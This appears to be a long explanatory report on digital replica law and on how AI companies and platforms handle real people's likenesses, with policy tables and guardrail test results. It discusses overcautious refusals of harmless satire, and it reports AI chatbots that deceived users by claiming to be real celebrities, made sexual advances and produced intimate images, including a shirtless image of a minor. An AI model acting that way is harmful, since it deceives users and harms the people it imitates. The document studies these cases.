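The limit on damages gives platforms a reason to take down satire that uses realistic replicas. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. The limit does not cover a platform that correctly identifies a replica and reasonably believes it is satire. A cautious moderator would therefore leave up a cartoon of a mayor and remove a realistic replica of the mayor, even if both make the same joke.

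Disclosing that a replica was made by AI, or that the person shown had not authorised it, would not be a defence, because the right protects a person's control over replicas of them as well as the audience's understanding. A seller could not avoid liability by putting "AI parody" under an ordinary imitation of a singer. A notice could still help indirectly. The biographical exception depends on whether viewers get the false impression that a recording is authentic, and a clear statement at the start of a film is evidence that they would not.

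### The dispute over free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Its article *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. The article appeared nine days before the committee vote, but its objection still applies because the committee kept the removal system. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) has also opposed the bill on free-speech grounds.

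The committee, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, approved the bill unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September the bill's main Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like *The Onion*, could break the law. He offered to work with Blackburn on the text.

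Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would help against online scams. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons of Delaware, pointed to the hearings and committee work already done on it and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Raw Story traced the dispute partly to a long quarrel between Cruz and Blackburn over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. A week later, *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* (Coats, 2026) described the bill as stalled. Cruz objected again on 17 November.

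Under the bill's plain wording, Cruz's examples look mostly safe. *The Onion*'s written articles contain no replicas, and its realistic videos are satire. A video of Trump flying a fighter jet over his opponents is at least commentary. But it is hard to see why the bill should protect a realistic fake of an opponent confessing to a crime, with no sign of a joke.

The critics have a stronger case about procedure. A satirist who would win in court could still lose the audience, because the platform decides first and risks more by leaving a video up than by removing it. The statutory wording adds to the uncertainty. In Jerry Falwell's case the Supreme Court rejected "outrageousness" as a test because jurors would apply their own tastes, and the same could happen with "bona fide" satire that serves "the public interest".

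Blackburn's argument about scams does not answer this objection. A scammer who clones a relative's voice is the easiest case for such a law, but a law against deceptive replicas alone would cover it. The bill also covers the fantasy film, which deceives nobody. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the aim as protecting people from replicas made without their consent, which is a reason to cover the film. The sponsors would do better to defend that reason directly. It has some support in the human cannonball's case, where the Supreme Court let a performer claim payment even though the broadcast misled no one.

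The bill also avoids two faults that led a federal judge to strike down California's election deepfake law. It covers flattering and hostile replicas alike, and it does not let strangers sue over them. Congress could fix the bill's weak points without giving up the right itself by dropping the notary requirement, shortening the 14-day period for political material, and extending the limit on damages to platforms that reasonably believe a video falls under an exception.

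### The states, Denmark and the European Union

While Congress debates, several states have passed their own digital replica laws. Blake lists Tennessee, California and Washington, and New York has them too. These laws serve different purposes, so a work that is lawful under one may violate another.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act comes closest to a general right. It extends the state's publicity law to voices and allows claims against people who distribute software whose main purpose is to copy a particular person without permission. California has two separate laws. AB 2602 makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. AB 1836 requires the heirs' consent for replicas of dead personalities in films,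 recordings and similar works, and sets damages of at least $10,000 for violations.

New York's law on digital replicas in fiction and music protects performers who lived in the state when they died. The legislature passed it in 2020 with digital actors in fictional roles in mind and strengthened its consent requirement in December 2025. A separate New York law regulates replica clauses in contracts, much as AB 2602 does.

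Denmark's government has proposed amending the country's copyright law to protect both performers and ordinary people against realistic imitations. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* still described the measure as a bill in October 2026. Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, but does not require anyone's consent. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

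| Law | What it covers | Satire and fiction | After death | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone's name, photograph, voice or likeness, and tools made mainly to copy a person without permission | Exempts satire, parody and works showing people as themselves, as far as the First Amendment protects them | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues | Since July 2024 |
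| California, AB 2602 | Contract terms that let a replica replace a performer's own work | No rule, because it governs contracts and not content | No term | Since January 2025 |
| California, AB 1836 | Replicas of dead personalities in films, recordings and similar works | Exempts satire, parody, and documentary or biographical portrayals of people as themselves | 70 years | Since January 2025 |
| New York, replicas of dead performers | Replicas in audiovisual works and musical performances | Exempts satire, parody and most portrayals of performers as themselves | 40 years | Since 2021, amended in December 2025 |
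| Denmark, likeness bill | Realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice, and of artists' performances | The draft exempts satire, parody, caricature and pastiche, with a limit for seriously harmful misinformation | 50 years | No |
| EU, AI Act Article 50(4) | Disclosure of deepfakes by professional users of AI | Allows a less intrusive notice for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works | No term, because it is a labelling rule | Since August 2026 |

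The American laws distinguish between playing oneself and playing a part. Under AB 1836, filmmakers could recreate a dead comedian in a drama about his life without asking his heirs, but would need their consent to cast him as a detective. Neither AB 1836 nor the New York law on dead performers covers the living, so a living footballer in those states would have to rely on older publicity rights, whose application to films is uncertain. The cutoff date in the NO FAKES bill, 2 January 2025, falls one day after AB 1836 took effect, so California's rule for the dead would survive alongside the federal one. Heirs could then have a claim in California even if they had failed to renew the federal right.

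Under Article 50(4), the AI Act would require the maker of the footballer's film only to mention the replica, in the credits or in some other way that does not spoil the viewing. A private person who makes such a clip for fun has no duty under the article, although a commercial satirist probably does. The notice does not replace consent under other European rules, so a footballer in Germany or France could still object under national laws on people's images. If the NO FAKES Act passed, a company releasing the film in both Europe and the United States would still need the notice in Europe if the footballer had given permission. In the United States, it would need his permission or a First Amendment defence, whether or not it included the notice.

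## What AI companies and platforms allow

The NO FAKES bill would let the maker of a general model decide whether the model draws real people. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, notes that the First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company may also refuse satire that the government could not ban. OpenAI has changed its rules on famous people several times since 2025 and has explained most of the changes, so its history is a good introduction to the choices other companies face.

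### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and applies to all the company's products. Users need a person's permission before they use that person's face or voice "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so the rule covers only uses that the audience could mistake for real.

The soap advertisement with Cranston's face probably breaks OpenAI's rule, since viewers would assume he had filmed it. A large notice saying he had not might satisfy the rule, but it would not defeat his publicity claim. A cartoon of the mayor as a villain would not mislead anyone, but OpenAI also bans "political campaigning", so the mayor's opponents cannot use its tools to make one for their campaign video. A comedian with no link to the campaign probably can.

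The policy does not mention public figures, parody or dead people. A satirist has to rely on its wording on authenticity, and an heir would have to argue that "someone" includes a person who has died. Film characters fall under its ban on attempts to infringe other people's intellectual property.

OpenAI is stricter about voices. Its *Service terms* cover Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. Customers may not use it to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and all necessary rights, and even with consent they must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The maker of the singer chatbot therefore could not use this tool to give it her voice without her consent, even if the chatbot were labeled "parody".

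OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also set a rule for photographs, telling users not to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, this stops a user from adding a clown's nose to a press photograph of the mayor, but not from asking for a new picture of her wearing one. The distinction makes more sense for private people, whom a model usually cannot draw without a photograph, than for politicians, whose photographs cartoonists have long altered.

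The main document on text is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 versions encouraged models to help with creative work on sensitive subjects while respecting people's privacy and creators' rights.

Software makes nearly all the individual decisions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks each request to the current image model against the rules. A second model then examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image, and can block any of them. OpenAI's list of content to guard against includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" and also "religious satire", which fits poorly with the company's stated support for satire.

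Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a rule wrongly, but the policy sets no deadline for an answer. OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from some rules after reviewing their plans and safeguards. A film studio could presumably ask for an exemption, but an individual satirist would have little chance of getting one.

### From a block to an opt-out list

OpenAI's earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, had technical measures meant to stop them from drawing any public figure. The company dropped this approach in March 2025, when it built image generation into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) said that the new model could often draw a public figure from a text prompt alone, and that the company would allow this for adult public figures. Filters would still block erotic, hateful and some violent images, as well as photorealistic pictures of famous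 children. Public figures could opt out of being drawn. OpenAI hoped that the change would help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave another reason in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She did not want the company to decide who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. She also argued that staff at AI companies tend to give too much weight to imagined harms and too little to small, everyday benefits such as better memes. She thought they overlook the useful things people would have made if the model had not refused.

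Jang's argument supports treating famous and ordinary people alike, but it does not settle what should happen to people who have expressed no wish. OpenAI could also avoid judging who is important by allowing pictures only of people who opt in. The reason to prefer an opt-out is that few politicians would agree to be mocked. That is a strong argument for allowing political satire, but it does little to justify putting an actor in a fantasy film, since a film-maker could ask him and pay him.

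An opt-out also leaves all the work to the person. An actor has to learn that the opt-out list exists, fill in the form, and do the same for every other company that has one. Opting out does not affect pictures that users have already made.

In the same release, OpenAI made the model refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which it described as a conservative choice. Oddly, OpenAI's rules automatically protected a living painter's style, which copyright does not cover, but protected an actor's face, which publicity law does cover, only if he asked.

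### Sora 2 and Martin Luther King Jr.

Six months later, OpenAI took the opposite approach to video. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) said the system would not generate public figures from text, and would block videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters". OpenAI described the model's video and audio as hyperrealistic, and acknowledged that some kinds of deception are hard for classifiers to detect because they depend on context.

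To use Sora's likeness feature, a person recorded video of themselves from several angles and a sample of their speech, then chose who could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that people could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. They could also set conditions, such as requiring that their likeness always wear a fedora. OpenAI said it would block music that imitated living artists and honour takedown requests from creators. The system was a good answer to the problem of consent, although Bryan Cranston's likeness still appeared without his permission.

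Neither launch document set a separate rule for the dead. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reported that users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain, Malcolm X and many others. Fake videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and King's daughter Bernice wrote "Please stop". Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that another video showed King wrestling Malcolm X, and that Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz asked why developers did not show the care they would want for their own families.

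On 16 October 2025, about two weeks after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures but said that they and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. It invited other estates to ask for the same treatment. The default had not changed, so most historical figures stayed available.

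OpenAI later said that relatives or representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to remove those figures, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. The talent agency CAA still objected that creators' rights were at risk. "Recently" is also a poor test, since Martin Luther King Jr. had been dead for 57 years when OpenAI acted on his estate's complaint. With a fixed limit, such as California's 70 years after death, families would at least know whether they could object.

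OpenAI's two principles also conflict. If speech about historical figures matters, an estate should not be able to stop a serious film or a pointed satire just by filling in a form. Under the NO FAKES bill, heirs could object to the grocery store video, but a documentary or genuine satire about King would be exempt. OpenAI's rule restricted less than the bill before a family complained, because it allowed anything, and more afterwards, because the family's wish applied to all videos, whether they were good or bad.

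Critics focused on the timing of OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI restricted fakes of public figures only after an outcry from families and an actors' union, according to a Fortune (2025) article about objections by the nonprofit Public Citizen. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, questions whether that approach serves society's interests. The criticism is fair for dead celebrities, because OpenAI could easily have identified their families before the launch. It is less convincing about the rules for living people, because OpenAI had a consent rule from the first day but failed to enforce it fully.

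### The closure of Sora

OpenAI first applied a loose rule to film characters as well. Days after the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rightsholders would have to opt in. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and ChatGPT's image tool. According to the announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, "fan-inspired videos" would arrive early in 2026, and a selection would appear on Disney+. The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices, so a user could have asked for an animated Disney character but not for the film star who played a live-action one. The judges in the *Cheers* case struggled to separate the actor from the character, a problem Disney and OpenAI handled by leaving the actor out.

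On 23 March 2026, OpenAI relaxed its rule on uploaded photographs, letting users animate pictures of family and friends after stating that the people in them had consented (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). OpenAI applied tighter filters to these videos than to those made with the characters feature, and still tighter ones to any picture that included children. It also offered people with a registered character a stricter setting to limit embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance. A dishonest user can easily claim to have consent, so any protection had to come from the filters.

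The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for the API, which other companies' software used to access the model. The Disney deal also ended, according to The Hollywood Reporter.

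Sora may return under another company's rules. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks between OpenAI and a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. The start-up's founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of Sora Bill Peebles, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. A Chinese summary, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), adds that the companies had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up. Neither company had commented publicly.

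Most of Sora's protections were separate programs that checked prompts and finished videos, so a company that received only the weights would not automatically get those filters. It would have to build its own system for consent, and its customers would be professionals who are more likely to hold licences but also better able to distribute a convincing replica widely.

### Google, xAI, Midjourney and Anthropic

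Other model makers draw the line in different places, and most of them revise their rules often, so the date of a rule matters.

Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI products forbade impersonating a person, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. It made exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Unlike OpenAI's current rule, it mentioned the dead, and it took into account the user's intent as well as the audience's possible reaction. Google's documentation for developers who used its image model Imagen was much stricter, and no setting allowed them to generate celebrities for any purpose. A company's filter may therefore block satire that its broad rule permits.

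The 2025 acceptable use policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, forbade violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, or depicting them pornographically. It did not generally ban pictures of public figures, and xAI's chatbot Grok drew politicians freely. Around the start of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok to undress women in photographs posted there. In January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for both paying and non-paying users. The policy's reference to publicity law had not prevented such edits, because a model cannot work out from it which edits to refuse.

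Midjourney, an AI image company, forbids using its service for political campaigns or to influence an election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, it also blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its guidelines had included a rule against offensive or inflammatory pictures of celebrities and public figures. That rule is hard to reconcile with satire, because most political cartoons offend someone. The company was less strict about film characters. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September, over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Superman. Midjourney argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use and that copyright does not give owners absolute control.

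Anthropic's Claude is mainly a text model, so the issue is what it writes about people. In its published 2025 instructions for the Claude apps, Anthropic told the model to write creative content about fictional characters but to avoid it for real, named public figures, and to avoid persuasive writing that attributes invented quotations to them. Taken literally, the first instruction would prevent Claude from writing a comic sketch about a president, a kind of speech that is among the best protected in American law. The second is easier to defend, because readers of a persuasive article may not know that a quotation in it is invented.

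These companies may have good reasons to allow more in text than in video, since readers know that somebody wrote a short story, while a realistic video looks like a record of events. Yet in 2025 Claude's instructions were stricter about a written sketch than Grok's rules were about a photorealistic picture.

### Film stars in Seedance 2.0

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0. The Irish film-maker Ruairí Robinson used a two-line prompt to make a widely shared clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The actors did not play any obvious film characters in the clip, but other users made videos of characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader.

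The Motion Picture Association accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works on a massive scale in a single day. Disney sent a legal demand that called ByteDance's service a "virtual smash-and-grab" of Disney's property. SAG-AFTRA objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. Sora 2 drew similar objections in October 2025.

ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards against users' unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. It had already suspended a feature that worried people in China, where a technology reviewer had found that Seedance could produce something close to his voice from only a photograph of him. A rule that covers only voice recordings is therefore too narrow, since a model may produce a recognisable voice without any sample from the user.

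In March ByteDance began offering the model in its video-editing app CapCut, starting in a small group of countries. It stopped users from making videos from uploaded images or footage containing real faces, and said it would block unauthorised characters. The rule on faces is stricter than Sora's consent system because it prevents people from using even their own. It is also easier to enforce, since software only has to detect a face, not identify the person or confirm their consent. But it would not catch a star whom the model generates from text alone, as in Robinson's clip, so ByteDance also needed to check the model's output.

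### Chatbots that speak as real people

Meta lets users create AI characters for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's services hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities without permission, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift.

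Reuters journalists talked to the chatbots over several weeks. The bots often insisted that they were the real stars, made sexual advances and proposed meetings. Some produced lifelike pictures of the women they imitated in lingerie or in the bath. When a reporter asked a chatbot based on a 16-year-old actor for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a shirtless one.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company's tools should not have made intimate pictures of famous adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and he blamed poor enforcement. Meta allowed images of public figures but banned "direct impersonation". Stone said that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parody, but Reuters found that some had no label. Meta removed about a dozen bots shortly before the article appeared.

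The label is the weakest part of Meta's answer. Telling users in a label that they are not talking to Swift may answer a complaint about deception, but these bots told users during the conversation that they were. Flirting on command did not make fun of Swift, either. The law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that the bots did not seem to qualify for the exception for new creative work in California's publicity law, because they simply used the stars' images. Meta also knew how to obtain permission, since it had paid actors including Judi Dench and John Cena to voice its assistant in 2024.

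Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbots, forbids impersonating real people without permission. It also shows users a notice that the character is not a real person and that what it says should be treated as fiction. In October 2024 Drew Crecente found a chatbot there using the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. The company removed it for breaking its rules. The notice did not address what upset her father, because no user would have thought the bot was really Jennifer.

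Character.AI treats film characters as a separate matter and removes them when their owners complain. In September 2025 Disney demanded that the company take down chatbots based on Disney characters, arguing that they infringed its copyright and that some had harmed its reputation by behaving inappropriately with children. Character.AI removed them and said it wanted to work with rightsholders. Since November 2025 it has barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with any of its characters.

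### Removal from platforms

Of the large platforms, YouTube has the most detailed published test for AI replicas. Since 2024, people have been able to ask it to remove AI-made content that imitates their face or voice. YouTube considers whether the content is realistic, whether the uploader disclosed that it was artificial, and whether viewers can identify the person. It also considers whether the content is parody, satire or otherwise of public interest, and whether it shows a well-known person in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate.

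Under this test, the Joker video of Karen Bass would probably stay up, and the secret recording that she calls fake would be a good candidate for removal. The fantasy film with the footballer is harder to judge. He looks realistic and can be identified, but the film is not satire and does not show him in a sensitive situation, and YouTube does not publish how much weight it gives each factor.

The person depicted normally has to request removal. YouTube can give the uploader 48 hours to remove or edit the video before its staff review the complaint. To help people find such videos, YouTube introduced likeness detection for creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator submits a government identity document and a short video of their face, and the system looks for matches in uploads. The creator reviews the matches and decides whether to request removal. Staff still assess each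 request under YouTube's rules, so a match does not automatically remove a parody. In March 2026 the company extended the tool to a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists.

This solves part of the search problem that troubled SAG-AFTRA, but only for people who give YouTube their biometric data. It also gives politicians a quick way to find unflattering imitations of themselves, so YouTube's judgement about satire matters more.

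Meta mostly labels AI content instead of removing it. The policy changed after Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of the company's decisions, ruled on an altered video of Joe Biden in February 2024. At the time, Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had not said. The board upheld the decision to leave the video up but called the rule incoherent because it did not cover other kinds of faking. Meta expanded its labels and, from July 2024, stopped removing manipulated videos unless they broke its other rules.

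Two later cases show how the board has treated political satire and fake celebrity endorsements. In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz, on a poster for the comedy film *Dumb and Dumber* that shows the two heroes pinching each other's nipples. Meta removed the picture as sexualised harassment and restored it when the board took up the case. The board criticised the company for suppressing political satire. In June 2025 the board ordered Meta to remove a manipulated video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to promote an online game. It also recommended that Meta let ordinary reviewers act on fake celebrity endorsements, a power the company had reserved for specialist teams.

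The two outcomes fit the distinction between a joke and a believable claim. They also show that the more junior reviewers, who see most content, were too strict with an obvious joke and had too little authority to remove an obvious fraud.

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI content. Its September 2025 guidelines ban AI content that uses a private adult's likeness without permission, or that falsely shows a public figure being bullied or making or receiving an endorsement. A fake political endorsement is therefore banned even with a label. TikTok gives private people more control than public figures, while YouTube applies the same test to both.

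X's rules focus on accounts. Since April 2025, parody accounts have had to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake" and use a different profile picture from the person they imitate. Putting the word first keeps it visible when an app shortens a long name. But the label is attached to the account, so it disappears when someone downloads a video and reposts it, much as Christopher Kohls's "parody" label disappeared when Musk shared his Harris video. X also prohibits deceptive manipulated media that is likely to cause harm, and relies heavily on user-written notes to correct misleading posts.

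Appeals mostly favour the person who posted the content. A user who loses an appeal to Meta can apply to the Oversight Board, but it chooses only a small number of cases and normally takes up to 90 days, which is far too long for a video about an election a week away. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about a decision, and lets them take the dispute to an independent body outside court. People who reported content can use these procedures too, so a singer can challenge a platform's rejection of their complaint.

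### The rules compared

The table gives each company's main rule and the date of the version described. Companies with separate rules for making and publishing content have more than one row.

| Company or service | Date | Real people | Satire and parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all products | November 2026 | No likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | No separate exception, but an obvious joke passes the authenticity test, except in campaigning |
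| OpenAI, Sora 2 (closed) | September 2025 to April 2026 | Living people only with consent, historical figures unless their families objected | No general exception to the consent rule |
| Google, generative AI | December 2024 | No deceptive impersonation of the living or the dead | Possible exception for artistic work |
| xAI, Grok | January 2025, with limits added in January 2026 | No violation of publicity rights, no sexualised pictures | No special rule |
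| Midjourney | 2024 | No political campaign pictures | Offensive pictures of public figures discouraged |
| ByteDance, Seedance in CapCut | March 2026 | No videos from uploads that show real faces | Same rule |
| Anthropic, Claude apps | 2025 | Avoids creative writing about named public figures | Same rule |
| Meta, chatbots | August 2025 | No direct impersonation | Allowed with a parody label |
| Character.AI | 2024 | No impersonation without permission | A notice on every chat, which does not replace permission |
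| YouTube | 2024 | Removal on request after weighing several factors | Counts in favour of keeping the video |
| Meta, posts | July 2024 | Labels for AI content, removal if it breaks another rule | Usually stays up |
| TikTok | September 2025 | No false endorsements, no private adults without permission | No exception for false endorsements |
| X | April 2025 | No deceptive media likely to cause harm | Parody accounts must say so at the start of their names |

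### Where the companies disagree

The largest disagreement is over whether people must object to being depicted or give consent first. OpenAI's image tool required people to object, while Sora 2 required users to get their consent. Jang defended the first approach by arguing that companies cannot foresee what people will create and should not judge who deserves protection. Families, actors and studios defend the second because a person cannot undo the harm of a video that millions have seen. The two arguments suit different requests. Politicians should not be able to opt out of caricature, so a model could draw the mayor as a cartoon villain without asking her. It could still refuse to put a lifelike Cranston in a new drama until he agrees, because actors should not have to opt out of unpaid performances.

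Companies also disagree about what a label can achieve. Meta treated a "parody" label as permission for a celebrity chatbot, and X makes one the main condition for accounts that imitate someone. OpenAI's voice terms and TikTok's ban on false endorsements apply with or without a label. Companies that rely on labels see the problem as deception, while those that require consent see it as a loss of control. A label is enough for a joke about a person but not for a substitute for their work, because an imitation can replace a performer even when the audience knows it isn't them.

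OpenAI forbids campaign use because it does not want its tools to manipulate or deceive people about decisions in their communities. Anthropic also used to ban campaign content broadly. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, explaining that the old rule had hindered legitimate political discussion and research. Anthropic's reasoning is better suited to satire, because the Joker video and the disputed recording of Bass could both come from a campaign, but only the recording could make a voter believe something false. A ban on campaigning is easier to apply to a known customer, but it would cover both, and a user who does not mention the campaign may avoid it.

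## How current models draw the line in practice

Sora 2 generated Bryan Cranston's face when OpenAI's consent rule was in force, so a company's written rules are a poor guide to what its model will do. Testers measure a model's behaviour by sending it a fixed set of requests and counting how often it refuses and how often the result shows a recognisable person. A model can fail by producing a harmful likeness or by refusing a harmless joke, but most published tests check only for harmful likenesses.

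### Differences between companies

The widest comparison comes from Sony, which owns a film studio and a record company as well as an AI laboratory. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,809 prompts, covering 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, to fourteen image models in March. They counted refusals from the services' error codes and used an AI model to judge whether each picture contained anyone or anything recognisable. The AI judge was right on only 68 per cent of the pictures that people had already checked, so the refusal counts are more reliable than the counts of recognisable pictures.

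The three models that anyone can download refused no prompts. Among the eleven that companies run as services, Stability AI's refused about 1 per cent of prompts, Google's 5 to 11 per cent, OpenAI's 11 and 16 per cent, Runway's 31 per cent, and Amazon's 37 and 50 per cent. All fourteen produced recognisable people, characters or logos in 14 to 49 per cent of attempts.

A much smaller test found an even wider spread. *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (AFP, 2026) reported that NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false news, asked three tools for pictures of the dead sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five living politicians. Grok made all five, Google's Gemini made four and ChatGPT made none. ChatGPT said it could not make pictures of real people that implied sexual abuse, so its refusals are weak evidence of how it treats politicians in other scenes. Grok's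 result fits an earlier finding by NewsGuard (2024), which in August 2024 found Grok at least 35 per cent more likely than DALL·E or Midjourney to make misleading news pictures on request.

Companies also refuse different things. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts for photographs. They sent every prompt to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller service, StarryAI, each week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17 per cent, Stability AI 15 per cent and StarryAI none. When either OpenAI or Stability AI blocked a prompt, the other also blocked it only about 10 per cent of the time.

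### Naming a person and describing one

The three strictest models in Sony's test, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80 per cent of the prompts that named their subject, and far fewer of those that only described it. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. Averaged over all fourteen models, prompts that named the subject produced a recognisable result about half the time, compared with a little over a quarter of the time for prompts that described it.

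That average combines very different results for characters and people. Descriptions of comic-book heroes and villains produced a recognisable character in nearly half of attempts, but descriptions of celebrities produced a recognisable person in only 7 or 8 per cent. A costume usually belongs to one character, while hair and eye colour fit thousands of people. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions of celebrities were generic. In a sample of 56 attempts at each across the fourteen models, they got a recognisable Wonder Woman 40 times and Daniel Craig 19 times, although the models refused twice as often for Wonder Woman.

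A user who describes Walter White may therefore well get the hat and glasses, but the test does not show whether the picture would also have Cranston's face. Sony's list of characters included Iron Man, whom Robert Downey Jr. played on film, but the AI judge gave each picture only one name, so the results do not distinguish Iron Man from Downey. Nobody has published data on how often a request for a character produces the actor's face, or on how models respond when the user names the actor, the role or both. These are the most important missing measurements for anyone deciding on the soap advertisement.

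### Images, video and voice

No published test has sent the same requests about real people to one company's text, image, video and voice products. The nearest substitute is a series of audits by NewsGuard. Its analysts take false claims from NewsGuard's own database and ask a tool to present them as fact, so a careful tool should refuse nearly all the requests.

For video, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims, rewording a request up to twice if it failed. They got videos for 16 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. They left out claims about named officials because OpenAI said it blocked public figures. For images, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tried 30 claims on Nano Banana Pro. It illustrated them all on the first attempt, including the nine that involved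 public figures.

Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested twenty false claims on each of three voice assistants, ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. They presented each claim in three ways, from an innocent question to a request for a script that treated the claim as true. ChatGPT and Gemini complied with about half of the script requests. Alexa+ never repeated a false claim, which Amazon attributed partly to its partnerships with news organisations.

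Google's image tool was therefore more compliant than its voice assistant, but the claims, dates and prompts differed, any of which may explain the gap. The voice test also did not measure imitation, because the assistants spoke in their own voices. Earlier, in 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that at least six voice-cloning tools could produce convincing election disinformation in the voices of leading American and European politicians, according to Dawn.

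OpenAI's own figures are also hard to compare across products. The company reported that Sora 2's final check caught 95.5 per cent of the videos that broke its rule on political persuasion, and so missed 4.5 per cent. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it reported that 0.35 per cent of political test prompts ended in an unsafe picture, but that figure includes the prompts that led to a harmless picture in the first place, which were the majority. The safeguards missed about 3.7 per cent of the rest, which is close to the figure for video.

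The image figures also rest on very few failures. The failure rates for political images were 0.35, 0.71 and 1.06 per cent for the new model, its cheaper version and its predecessor, consistent with one, two and three failures out of 282 pictures. OpenAI says none of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant. It does not report a separate rate for fabricated depictions of real people, which it groups with religious figures and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

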